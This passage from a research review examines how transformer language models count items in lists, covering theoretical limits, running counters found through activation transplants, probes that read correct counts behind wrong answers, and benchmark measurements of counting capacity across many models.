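N is the number of times one token repeats in a test sequence, m is the number of different tokens, d is the number of dimensions, L is the number of layers and H is the number of heads per layer. R is the length of the longest token vector, and K₁ and K₂ limit how much the value matrices and MLP blocks can magnify a difference. The proof takes the two tokens with the most similar vectors and compares two sequences. One starts with N copies of the first token, the other starts with N copies of the second, and both end with one copy of the first. The correct counts of the first token differ by N although the inputs are almost the same, so the network has to magnify a tiny difference into a large one.

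For models of realistic size, this bound is very weak. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If R, K₁ and K₂ are all 1, the bound rules out exact counting only for sequences of more than about 10^51 tokens, so it does not explain why such a model would fail on a list of a few hundred items.

The paper's experiments are more informative. Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions on sequences with up to 512 different tokens. The models made larger errors as the vocabulary grew, until they did no better than guessing the average count. Models with more dimensions handled larger vocabularies. The researchers describe a sharp transition when the vocabulary size exceeds the number of dimensions, but they also report that performance declines steadily and that extra layers and heads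 delay the decline. When tokens share dimensions, counting seems to become gradually harder rather than impossible beyond a threshold.

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves a more favourable result, that transformers can express any property defined by polynomial inequalities between token counts, such as whether the number of a's times the number of b's exceeds the square of the number of c's. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

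### Relation-based and inventory-based counting

Behrens and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to replace each letter in a sequence with the number of times it appears, so that A B D D B B becomes 1 3 2 2 3 3. They identified two strategies for this task.

Relation-based counting compares the letters with one another in the attention head. In the simplest construction, each letter has a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others, and the vector for the start token is the sum of all the letter vectors. The head skips the softmax and uses the dot products themselves as weights. At a B in the example, the three B's and the start token each get a weight of 1, and the other letters get 0. The head's output plus the original vector for B is then

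v_B + v_start + 3·v_B

If the alphabet is A to D, the dot product of this vector with v_start is 1 + 4 + 3 = 8. The same calculation gives 7 for D and 6 for A, so subtracting 5 from each result leaves the count. A single neuron can do this for every letter.

In inventory-based counting, the MLP block does the comparison. The head averages all six tokens, so every position receives the same histogram of 1/6 A, 3/6 B and 2/6 D. The MLP block has one neuron for each letter of the alphabet, with a threshold of 1. At a B, adding the original vector raises the entry for B from 0.5 to 1.5, while the other entries stay below the threshold. The neuron for B outputs the 0.5 above the threshold, and multiplying this by six gives the count of 3.

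The researchers tested both strategies on ten-letter sequences from an alphabet of 32 letters. With a start token and more than 32 dimensions, models came close to 100% accuracy with very few hidden neurons. Without a start token, models with softmax attention also needed at least about 32 hidden neurons, one per letter. Softmax makes the attention weights add up to one, so anything all the letters have in common is the same in the output regardless of the count. A start token avoids this because the head does not have to count it.

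In one trained model with 99.9% accuracy, the weight on the start token varied with the count. When the researchers changed the start token's share of the vector, the predicted count changed too. But the head attended more to non-matching letters than to matching ones, whereas the simple construction does the opposite. This works when all sequences have the same length, because fewer non-matching letters mean more matching ones. Such a model would probably fail on sequences of other lengths.

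Relation-based counting looks more practical for a large model than inventory-based counting, which would need about 128,000 neurons to cover the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B. That is roughly nine times as many as one of the model's MLP blocks has. A model could keep an inventory of only the most common items, but it would need another way to count the rest.

### Counting past the trained length

A person who can count to 50 and knows that 51 comes next can count 51 objects. Chang and Bisk examined whether transformers generalise this way by training them on counts up to 50 and testing them on counts from 51 to 100. With plain training, accuracy on the larger counts was 0% for every position encoding. Adding the sequence of numbers up to 100 to the training data did not help, so a model that has learned what follows 50 may still be unable to count 51 letters.

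Two changes to the training data helped a lot. In the first, the model counted a helper letter up to 100 but the main letter only up to 50. The second also started some counts from a number such as 31, so that the data included high numbers without long counts of the main letter. The table gives the accuracy of two-layer models on counts of the main letter from 51 to 100.

| Position encoding | Helper letter | Helper letter and shifted start |
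|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sinusoidal vectors | 76.4% | 100% |
| Learned vectors | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| Rotary | 100% | 78.7% |
| One number for the position | 92.9% | 18.3% |

No encoding in the study was best for every form of counting. With one layer instead of two, accuracy on the second task never exceeded 13.6%. These figures overstate typical accuracy, because Chang and Bisk report the best of five training runs at its best point in training.

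Older recurrent networks succeeded on every task. They process one token at a time and pass an updated state to the next, so they can add one as many times as necessary. A transformer layer processes all the tokens at once, so an item in layer 5 can use what earlier items held after layer 4, but not what they compute in layer 5. If each item adds one to the previous item's count, each additional item requires another layer. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) points out that a counter updated layer by layer can therefore count only to about the number of layers, or a fixed multiple of it.

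A model could get around this limit by adding the totals of blocks of items. If item 8 already has the total for items 5 to 8, it can attend to item 4 and add the total for items 1 to 4 in a single step. The blocks could double in size with each layer, so six layers would be enough for 64 items.

### A counter that continues from one list to another

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, looked for a running counter in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 and two models that also process images. They gave the language models lists of one to nine fruits and asked how many there were. They tested what number each item's activations encoded with a method called CountScope, which copies the activations into a short prompt with a placeholder item and a counting question, then checks which number the model gives. Unlike a probe,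 CountScope relies on the model's own answer.

Qwen2.5's results depend strongly on whether the fruits are all the same. The table gives the probability of the item's true place in the list, first from the item and then from the comma just before it.

| Place in the list | Item, same fruit throughout | Item, all fruits different | Comma before the item, all fruits different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
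| 4 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Hasani and colleagues describe the signal in mixed lists as slightly weaker, but it has almost disappeared by the seventh item. It is still clear at the commas.

These numbers could represent position rather than a count, since the two are the same in a simple list. To help separate them, the researchers replaced the activations of the first few items in one list with those of the last few items in another. For example, they could replace the activations of the first two apples in a list of five with those of the last two apples in a list of six. The text still has five apples, but a running counter should continue from 6 through the remaining three apples and end at 9.

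This usually happened when the question came before the list. With two transplanted items, the average probability of the predicted total was 0.82 in Qwen2.5 and 0.70 in Llama 3. The next item in the list also carried the next number after the transplanted count. Neither the item's absolute position nor a fresh count of the apples before it would give that number, so this is good evidence that items build on the count carried by earlier ones.

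The evidence is less consistent in other conditions. When the list came before the question and the researchers transplanted the items together with their commas, the average probability of the predicted total never exceeded 0.23 in either model. Transplanting a single item also failed. The main paper reports a score of 0.23 for this case in Qwen2.5, but that score averages the rise in the predicted answer's probability and the fall in the original answer's probability. Hasani and colleagues' 2026 supplement shows that the predicted answer had a probability of 0.00, so the whole score came from the fall in the original answer's probability.

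The model seems to answer with the highest number it finds in the list, rather than simply copying the number on the last item. When Hasani and colleagues replaced only the last item with one from a longer list, the answer tended to follow the longer list. When the replacement came from a shorter list, the answer tended to be one less than the original count. For example, if the last item in a list of seven came from a list of three, the model would answer 6. The effect was weaker with shorter source lists.

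In lists with groups of different fruits, the counter restarts with each group. After two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the count at the last apple is 4 rather than 6. But if only one other fruit interrupts the apples, the count continues. A counter like this cannot give the total number of apples in the list, so the model would need another way to add the groups.

The number of layers also seems to matter. In Qwen2.5, the counts from 1 to 9 become readable one after another between about layer 5 and layer 16, which Hasani and colleagues take as a sign that the number of layers limits counting. At that rate, the model would reach its last layer at about 17 items. But many models count further, and the median in a recent survey of 205 models was 50 items. Models probably don't reach these longer counts by advancing one item at a time, and nobody has yet shown whether they instead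 count blocks of items and add up the results.

### How much the counter depends on commas

The clear signal on the commas suggests that a model may count separators instead of items. Hasani and colleagues tested this by giving every comma in a list the activations of the first comma. For lists of six or more items, the probability of the correct answer fell by at least 0.97.

The supplement also reports what happens when the commas themselves change. These are the accuracies for lists of one repeated fruit, with the question at the end:

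| Separators | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commas | 91.7% | 94.4% |
| Some commas missing | 55.6% | 8.3% |
| Some commas repeated | 8.3% | 55.6% |
| Some commas replaced by other separators | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| No commas | 97.2% | 19.4% |

Llama 3 seems to need the commas to count the items. Qwen2.5 counts just as well without commas, so it has another method, but irregular commas still cause it to miscount. Every figure is a multiple of 1/36, so the sample may be small.

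*Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which reports research on images, argues that readings from such simple artificial data are unreliable and that CountScope does not reveal which components do the counting. The first objection carries less weight for the text experiments, because the transplants change the model's answer as predicted. CountScope also worked on repeated words in short sentences, where the number that matched a word's place had an average probability of 0.81. The second objection is fair, because Hasani and colleagues show where the count is and how it behaves, but not which heads or MLP blocks add one to it. They say that a complete circuit is still missing.

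### Further tests of the counter

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested two related interventions on six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. In the first, they found the direction that best tracks the count and shifted the activations along it at every item, from the middle layers onwards. In three models, a shift equivalent to one item per list item moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5, while random shifts had little effect. The other three models did not respond. Even in the models that responded, the answer moved at most half as far as it should have if this direction carried the whole count.

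The second intervention resembles the transplant between fruit lists. Dai and Fan replaced the activations of the last 8 to 12 items with those from a list of a different length, usually from layer 8 onward, and then let the list continue. The model's answer matched the transplanted count plus the new items in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for gemma-4-26b and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Transplants from a list with the same count changed nothing. The count therefore carries forward in larger models too, though for two of these three the answer matched exactly in fewer than half of the cases.

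The results differ when the items are scattered through a long text. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* studies Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on texts of about 10,000 tokens, in which the models had to count short records among unrelated prose. When the models answered directly, the final token of each record carried some information about the record's place in the order. However, matching that token's activation to the average activation for each of the ten places identified the correct place only 46% of the time in Qwen and 40% in Gemma. Changing the count at the last record did not reliably change the answer, although the researchers tried this on only ten prompts per model, each with three records.

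The answer depended more on a group of heads that attend from the answer position to most of the records at once. Removing 32 such heads in Qwen changed the answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4% for random heads in the same layers. Removing six in Gemma changed it by 24.7%, compared with 6% for random heads.

### A running counter or a single tally

For short, regular lists, the evidence suggests that transformers keep a running count. Two research groups copied a count from one list into another and found that the model continued from there, which would be unlikely if it tallied the items only once, at the end. The evidence is fairly strong for lists of up to nine identical items that come after the question, and much weaker for lists that come before it.

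The counter seems more complicated than Hasani and colleagues suggest. They call it memoryless, meaning that each update depends only on the latest count. If it were, transplanting one item should be enough, but it took at least two, and Dai and Fan transplanted 8 to 12. The count may be spread over several neighbouring items and commas.

For scattered records, the evidence better fits a tally at the answer position, because the attention heads that read many records at once have a large effect and the counts on individual records are noisy. A model could also combine the two methods by numbering the items as it reads them and then looking across the whole list for the answer. This would explain why a smaller count on the last item lowers the answer by only one.

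None of these experiments on large models tests whether a head's weight on the start token falls as 1/(n + 1). A model could use that weight to produce the final tally or to supply the number that each item carries. The continuing counts rule out one version of this method, in which the model recounts all the earlier items at each new one, because the item after two transplanted apples would then carry 3 instead of 7.

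## Correct counts inside the model, wrong counts in the answer

A model can keep a count as it reads a list and still give the wrong total. Several studies from 2026 argue that in many counting errors, the right number is present in the model's activations but does not reach the answer. The studies rely heavily on probes, so their case depends on whether the model could have used the counts that researchers can read from its activations.

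### A late MLP block that changes the total

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five small chat models a list that repeated "apple" ten times and asked how many times the word appeared. Qwen2.5 3B and 7B answered 10, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. Llama 3.2 1B also answered 8 for all other tested lengths from 8 to 15 words.

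Venkatesh looked for the correct count by training a probe on each layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, using 13 prompts with 3 to 15 repeated words. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probe's R² was above 0.99 from the first layer onwards. For counts spread evenly from 3 to 15, that means a typical error of less than 0.4 words, so rounding would usually give the right number. In the middle layers, the probe was more accurate on repeated words, which the model miscounts, than on lists of different words, which it counts correctly.

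The logit lens shows where the wrong answers appear. In Llama 3.2 1B, the highest-scoring number was 12 before the MLP block in layer 14 of 16 and 8 after it. In the 3B model, the highest-scoring number changed from 10 to 14 at the MLP block in layer 26 of 28. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the corresponding block is in layer 24 of 28. Venkatesh concludes that these blocks, which are 85% to 93% of the way through their networks, overwrite a correct count with a fixed wrong answer.

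However, in the 1B model the block replaced a 12, not a 10, for every list length tested from 8 to 15. In the 3B model, the block also replaced a 10 when the list had 11 or 12 words. A probe may have been able to read the correct count, but the model had not turned it into the correct answer by that point.

Removing the block gave different results in the two models. When Venkatesh set its output to zero in the 1B model, the answer for ten words was still 8. For 12 and 15 words it changed from 8 to 16, and for eight words it changed from the correct 8 to 7. In the 3B model, Venkatesh instead replaced the block's output with its average output on lists of different words:

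| Number of repeated words | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer after the replacement | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

These answers are within one of the true count, so the rest of the 3B model does seem to represent a roughly correct count. But the test used only one wording of the question.

Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. The 3B model answered correctly when commas, newlines or vertical bars separated the words, and when a differently worded prompt asked "how many". The 1B model answered 8 for ten copies of "apple", "cat", "the", "a" or "X", but 10 for ten copies of the digit 1 or 0. Venkatesh suggests that the late block has learned to associate a format with a number, much like a key-value pair in the key-value account of MLP blocks. The association holds only over a limited range, and the answers start to rise on lists of more than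 about 30 words.

### Letters in a word

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied a different task, counting how often a letter occurs in a word, such as the i's in "distribution". They tested 12 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts whose correct answers were 1, 2 and 3 equally often. The base models were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Instruction tuning raised accuracy only to around 40%.

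The researchers trained a separate probe for each letter and tested it on words that were not in the training data. In Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy depended on where the probe read the activations:

| Where the probe reads | What it predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A single token | The letter's count in that token | Above 90% in early layers |
| Last token of the word | The letter's count in the word | Mostly above 80% |
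| Last token of the prompt | The letter's count in the word | Below 80% |

Some of the information seems to get lost on its way to the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer. Datta and colleagues patched activations from one prompt into another and found small contributions scattered over many layers, but no single attention head that carries the information.

They also report that late layers suppress the correct answer. They measured this with the logit lens, tracking the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the correct one. On about 100 wrong answers from each model, the last layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30% in Qwen2.5 3B and 7% in Llama 3.2 3B. In the Llama model, nearly all of the effect came from the last MLP block. In the Qwen model, the last layer's attention heads contributed about as much as its MLP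 block.

The word "suppress" implies that the correct answer was stronger in earlier layers. But the gap would also widen if the model didn't clearly favour any answer until the last layers. The sample contains only wrong answers, so the answer it then settled on would always be wrong. The patching results offer some support for suppression, because one late attention head in Qwen2.5 3B consistently pushed the output away from the correct answer.

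A letter count is also closer to a stored fact than a count of apples in a list. "Distribution" has three i's in every text, so a model could store this as a property of the word. The probe might then be detecting the model's knowledge of spelling rather than a count made in response to the question. Probing for the count of a letter that the question does not mention would help distinguish these possibilities.

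Datta and colleagues did not run control probes on random labels. They argue that these are unnecessary because the test words never appear in training, so a probe cannot succeed by memorising words. However, a probe could still rely on a correlated property such as word length, since longer words tend to contain more of any given letter and models represent the length of their tokens.

### Seven models with different errors

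If all models failed to count for the same reason, they would probably make similar mistakes. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) tested this in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* by giving seven chat models the same 1,300 prompts. Each prompt asked how many items were in a bracketed list of 3 to 15. The items were common English words, rare English words, words from another language, words from several languages, or random strings of letters and digits.

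The third column below compares accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items with accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15, across all five kinds of list. The last column covers common words only.

| Model | Accuracy on common words | Even minus odd lengths | Most frequent wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | +10 points | 13, 14, 15 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | +40 points | 12, 14, 8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58% | +36 points | 12, 13, 8 |
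| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 45% | +39 points | 12, 6, 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | −24 points | 11, 10, 12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | +24 points | 10, 11, 12 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | +5 points | 11, 8, 9 |

Qwen2.5 32B was right on all 20 lists of ten common words but on only one of the 20 lists of 11, where it tended to answer 12. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong on common words, its answer was too low 99% of the time. Unlike the larger Gemma model, Gemma 2 9B did not tend to answer with even numbers. It gave the same mid-range number for many of the longer lists.

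Training seems to strengthen some of these habits. The base version of Qwen2.5 32B already did 47 points better on common words with even lengths than on those with odd lengths, and instruction tuning widened the gap to 77 points. The researchers looked for an explanation in how often numbers appear in OLMo's training data but did not find one.

They then trained probes on 520 lists of common words, reading the last layer at the position where the answer begins. When a model's answer was wrong, its probe gave the right count 85% to 96% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels were right about 7% of the time. Probes trained to predict the model's answer matched that answer in only 40% to 76% of the same cases, so the true count was easier to read from the layer than the model's wrong answer.

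To test whether one repair would work across models, Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the output of a late MLP block by −0.5. This corrected 20% of the errors on odd-length lists in Qwen2.5 32B and 25% in Qwen2.5 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B. Gemma also tends to replace odd numbers with even ones, and its internal count is just as readable as the Qwen models', so the same mistake may have different causes in different models.

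Even in Qwen2.5 32B, the repair corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. When the researchers varied the block's strength more gradually, accuracy rose on even lengths and fell on odd ones. The block appears to shift the balance between answers rather than hide a correct count that reappears once the block is removed.

### How much tokenisation explains

The most familiar explanation for counting errors is tokenisation. A model receives text as tokens rather than individual letters, and a list item split into several tokens may be harder to recognise as one item.

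In lists of 15, the random strings in Ait Hou and colleagues' test use about four times as many tokens per item as common words, so they should be harder to count if this explanation is right. But all seven models were more accurate on the random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Venkatesh's lists are also evidence against the explanation, because each repeated word was a single token and three of the five models still miscounted them.

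However, the random strings in this comparison differ in more than their number of tokens. They also look very different from one another, which may make them easier to keep apart and could hide some loss of accuracy from the extra tokens. A cleaner test would give a model the same items with different token boundaries.

Tokenisation remains a better explanation for errors with letters. The probes show that the model still has information about a word's spelling after the word becomes a token, but it has to recover that information from its weights. Hiraoka and Okazaki's probe for the character at a given place in a token was right only about half the time in LLaMA2-7B. Tokenisation and late suppression could also contribute to the same error, since uncertain knowledge of a word's letters would do little to overcome a strong tendency to answer 1.

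### Count directions and digit tokens

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) proposes a geometric reason why a correct count might not reach the answer. The main experiments use Qwen3 8B and passages that mention cats among other animals. Probes read the number of cats with an R² of up to 0.997, but even when the model could choose only among the digits 1 to 9, it answered correctly 13.7% of the time, slightly better than chance.

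The model's output matrix has one row for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the final vector. Garcia compared the rows for the nine digits with the direction that a probe uses to read the count. The cosine similarities never exceeded 0.032 in absolute value, about the same as for random vectors. Moving an activation along the count direction would therefore hardly change the digits' scores.

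Retraining only the nine digit rows raised accuracy to 60.7% when the model had to choose a digit, but lowered it from 7.2% to 0% when the model could write freely. Training small additions to the attention heads instead raised free-writing accuracy to 83.1%. Garcia concludes that attention also fails to bring the count to where the output matrix can use it. The baseline is uncertain, though, because the unmodified model's free-writing accuracy ranged from 0.1% to 38.8% depending on the prompt format and the answer's length limit.

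The misalignment itself probably does not prevent correct answers. After the successful attention training, the count direction in an early layer was just as far from the digit rows as before. An early representation does not have to point towards digit tokens because later layers can convert it, as GPT-J's later layers do when they turn a helix for a sum into a written answer.

Garcia's most accurate probes also read the average activation over all the tokens that mention a cat, which the output matrix never receives. To compute that average, the researcher has already picked out the cats, which is a large part of the task. Averaging might even create a readable count. If the first "cat" had a different vector from the later ones, it would make up 1/n of an average over n cats, so a probe could recover n even if no token held a count.

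The nine retrained rows are in effect a probe at the last token, and they gave the right digit 60.7% of the time, compared with 98.7% for the probe on the averaged activations. A simple probe therefore recovers the count much less often at the position where the model chooses its answer.

### A probe may be reading length

When every item in a list is the same word, the count is also the length of the list. If the rest of the prompt is 40 tokens long, the last token is at position 50 with ten apples and 51 with eleven. A probe that reads only position would predict the count perfectly. Probes can read position from the early layers of many models, and even from an untrained transformer.

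Venkatesh's 13 prompts cannot separate the two quantities. Testing the probe on each prompt in turn, after training it on the others, rules out memorised answers, but the probe could still be using position. The lists of common words that Ait Hou and colleagues used have a similar weakness, because most such words are single tokens. Venkatesh also tried a list of nine apples and one banana, where the two quantities differ. Qwen2.5 3B, which had counted ten apples correctly, answered 10, the length of the list.

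A more readable count did not mean a correct answer in these models either. At the final layer of Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, which both counted ten apples correctly, the R² was 0.86 and 0.84, or an error of about 1.5 items. It was 0.93 in Llama 3.2 3B, which answered 14. Turning a count into an answer can make the count less readable. The Qwen models write 10 as two tokens, so at this point they need to have determined only the first digit.

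Dai and Fan controlled for length by mixing the counted item with other items, so that the count and the total length varied independently. In six open models, separate probes could predict the count (R² from 0.70 to 0.99) and the length (R² from 0.37 to 1.00), and the two probe directions were mostly close to perpendicular. The models therefore represent something about the count that is distinct from length.

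The probes recovered only a rough estimate of the count, however. They gave the exact count on 19% to 29% of the mixed lists and came within one item on 43% to 86%. The models' own answers were right 10% to 48% of the time, less often than the probes for three models and more often for the other three. Probes trained on lists of identical items failed on mixed lists, which suggests that they had learned to detect length, or a form of the count specific to identical items.

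The probes also do worse on lists too long for the model to count reliably. Just beyond that limit, the early-layer probe's prediction rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 for each additional item in five of the six models, and by less in the sixth. At the last layer, the prediction fell as the true count rose. No probe gave the exact count more than 11% of the time, which was worse than the models' own answers, so there is no sign that the models contained an exact count that was missing from their answers.

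Some of this decline may come from the probes, because Dai and Fan trained them on shorter lists. In a similar test, Ait Hou and colleagues trained probes on lists of 3 to 10 items and applied them to lists of 11 to 15. The predictions levelled off at about 9.9 and were never right. If counts lie on a curve, a direction fitted to one part of the curve may not fit the next part.

### Changing the count at the last token

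If a model answers using the count that a probe reads at the last token, changing that count should change the answer. Dai and Fan moved the activation along the probe's count direction until the probe would read a different count. The answer almost never changed in any of the six models or at any of the four depths they tested. Some of these edits were large. In one model, a change of 20 counts moved the activation by more than half the distance between two real examples.

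They then replaced the last token's activation with one from a list of a different length. At the final layer, this made each model produce the first token of the other list's answer in all 20 trials. It still did so when they reset the activation's component along the count direction to its original value. Transplanting only that component never did. The count direction accounts for 3% to 9% of the squared difference between two such activations, so the experiment mainly shows that the answer is elsewhere in the activation.

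Dai and Fan found that the part of the activation that carries the answer lies along the directions of the output matrix's rows for number tokens. Transplanting only this part transferred the answer in five of six models, and deleting it destroyed most answers in all six. These results partly follow from the models' design, since a token's score depends on its row by definition.

The answer appears in the last token's activation at similar depths when a model counts, copies a number from the prompt or looks one up in a short list. In Llama 3.3 70B, transplanting that activation transfers the answer from layer 68 of 80 onward for counting and copying, and from layer 65 onward for looking up. Models therefore seem to use these late directions to produce numbers in general.

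The models had counted most of these lists correctly, so the readable direction at the last token does not produce the answer even when the answer is right. Finding that direction intact after a wrong answer therefore does little to explain the error. The model could still use a count held elsewhere, and edits across the list items changed the answers of three of the models.

### Unused counts in a vision model

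A model can contain a readable count that has no effect on its answer and still count correctly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same mismatch in a vision transformer trained on simple images of one to ten black shapes, which it counted with 100% accuracy. The model divides an image into patches, each with its own token, and makes its prediction from an additional summary token.

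The researchers copied activations between an image with two shapes and the same image with one shape removed. In the middle layers, copying the activations of the token for the shape that appears in both changed the prediction from 1 to 2, even though a probe could barely read the total from such tokens. In the last layers, a probe could read the total from them with more than 90% accuracy, but copying their activations had no effect. By then, the model had apparently finished passing information from the shapes to the summary token.

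By contrast, a probe could read the total from the summary token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the prediction only in the last layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information to this token in the middle layers, which replaces whatever the researchers copy in. A failed edit therefore shows only that changing a representation at that place and depth has no lasting effect, and the model may still use the representation.

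### What "the model has the count" can mean

The claim that a model has the count may mean only that researchers can train a probe to read it. There is strong evidence that they can do this for short lists. However, they train the probe using the correct counts, which the model isn't given, and on lists of identical words the probe may only need to read the length.

A stricter meaning is that the model can use the count in later steps. The transplants between lists support this for several models, but mostly on lists that those models can count. The best evidence for a list that a model miscounts comes from Venkatesh, who replaced the late block in Llama 3.2 3B. The answers were then within one of the true count. That experiment covered one model, one wording and six list lengths.

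The claim can also mean that the model had the right answer until a later component replaced it, but this version is the least certain. In Llama 3.2 1B, the late block replaced one wrong number with another, and in Qwen2.5 32B, weakening such a block spoiled more answers than it corrected. A proper test would need lists that the model miscounts, with count and length varied separately. Researchers could then change the model's internal count before the suspected block, disable the block and see whether the answer follows the change.

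The models in these studies are also small or fairly old. Venkatesh, Datta and colleagues, and Ait Hou and colleagues used open models released in 2024 and early 2025, and Garcia used models with up to 14 billion parameters. Dai and Fan included newer ones, such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, but none with more than 120 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot run these experiments on the leading closed models, so nobody has shown whether those models miscount for the same reasons.

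## How far current models can count, and what written reasoning adds

Testing how far a model can count requires no access to its weights, so Dai and Fan could include closed models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the 205 they tested. In the same study, they also ran internal probes and compared models with and without reasoning switched on, meaning that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

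### Measuring counting capacity

The model had to count the occurrences of "a" in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and reply with a single integer. The sequence grew one item at a time, and the model had one attempt at each length. It could not use tools, and only the exact number was right.

Counting capacity is the length up to which a model gives the exact count more often than not. The first mistake would be a poor measure, because it is usually an isolated slip. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model went on to count a longer sequence correctly. Dai and Fan instead looked for the length k that best divides the answers into a mostly right part and a mostly wrong part. For each k, they calculated

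fit(k) = c₁ ln(c₁/n₁) + w₁ ln(w₁/n₁) + c₂ ln(c₂/n₂) + w₂ ln(w₂/n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of answers for sequences of length up to k, of which c₁ are right and w₁ are wrong, and n₂, c₂ and w₂ are the corresponding counts for longer sequences. The capacity is the k with the highest fit, provided more than half the answers are right up to k and fewer than half beyond it.

Suppose a model counts correctly up to 50, except for a slip at 30, and then gets everything from 51 to 60 wrong except 54. Splitting the answers after 50 gives a fit of −8.2, while using a single accuracy for all 60 gives −27.0. The difference of 18.9 is well above the method's required margin of ln 60, or 4.1. The model's capacity is therefore 50, and the slip at 30 has little effect on the result.

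### A median of 50 items

Every model whose limit the test could establish lost count eventually. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, Gemini 3.7 Flash 352 and Llama 3.2 1B only 2. These are some of the models that Dai and Fan tested with reasoning both off and on:

| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
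|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 133 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83 | At least 41 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | At least 70 |

"At least" means that the model ran out of tokens before its counting limit was clear.

Newer models are not reliably better. Capacity in the Claude Opus line fell by more than two thirds between versions 4.6 and 4.8, although the price stayed the same and scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, went up. Across all models, median capacity rose from 35 for those released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window, the amount of text a model can take in, grew about 80-fold. The 2023 figure comes from only four models, and the median for 2024 was 27, so progress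 since 2024 looks somewhat faster.

The failure is sudden. In repeated tests near its limit, Claude Fable 5 was right at least 80% of the time at 313 items but only 20% of the time at 345. The length at which a model fails is fairly stable, although single tests of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%. The gap between Claude Opus 5's two results may therefore be only variation between tests.

### Errors of exactly one hundred

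When a sequence exceeds a model's counting capacity, some wrong answers are off by a fixed amount, often a few items, or often 50 or 100 in longer sequences. In other cases, the model gives the same round number for a range of sequence lengths.

Gemini 3.7 Flash makes especially regular errors. In one test, 32 of its 47 wrong answers past its capacity were exactly 100 too low. Dai and Fan wondered whether the model was dropping a hundred as it wrote the digits, so they asked for the number in words. Of its 62 wrong answers, 31 were still 100 too low, such as "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297. When they asked only for the last digit, the model was right in 233 of 240 tests, on sequences of up to 479 items.

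A number helix could produce such errors, because it represents the last digit separately from the number's overall size. However, Gemini 3.7 Flash may instead skip a hundred while writing the roughly 1,800 tokens of reasoning that precede its answer. Gemma 4 26B gives clearer evidence because it was tested with reasoning off. Its most common error was to answer exactly ten too low, in 11 of its 49 wrong answers.

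### The effect of symbols and separators

If a model counted abstract items, it would count any symbol equally well. Dai and Fan tested this on 16 models with 11 encodings, which varied either the symbol or the separator. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs.

| Model | "a" with commas | "α" with commas | "a" with spaces | "a" with section signs |
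|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 96 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 177 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 84 | 42 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 10 |

The number of tokens per item explains only about 1% of the variation within a model. Some models may rely on familiar separators, as Llama 3 relies on commas when it counts fruits.

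Models that count further with one encoding usually count further with the others. Differences between models account for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity (95% interval 50% to 88%). Encoding alone accounts for 6%, and the rest comes from encodings that affect models differently and from random variation between tests. The share due to models is high partly because these models have very different capacities. Among six open models with more similar capacities, it is 39%, and encoding accounts for 30%. A single capacity figure is therefore better for comparing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with DeepSeek V3.2 than for predicting how far either would count in a new kind of list.

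### Reasoning leaves the median unchanged

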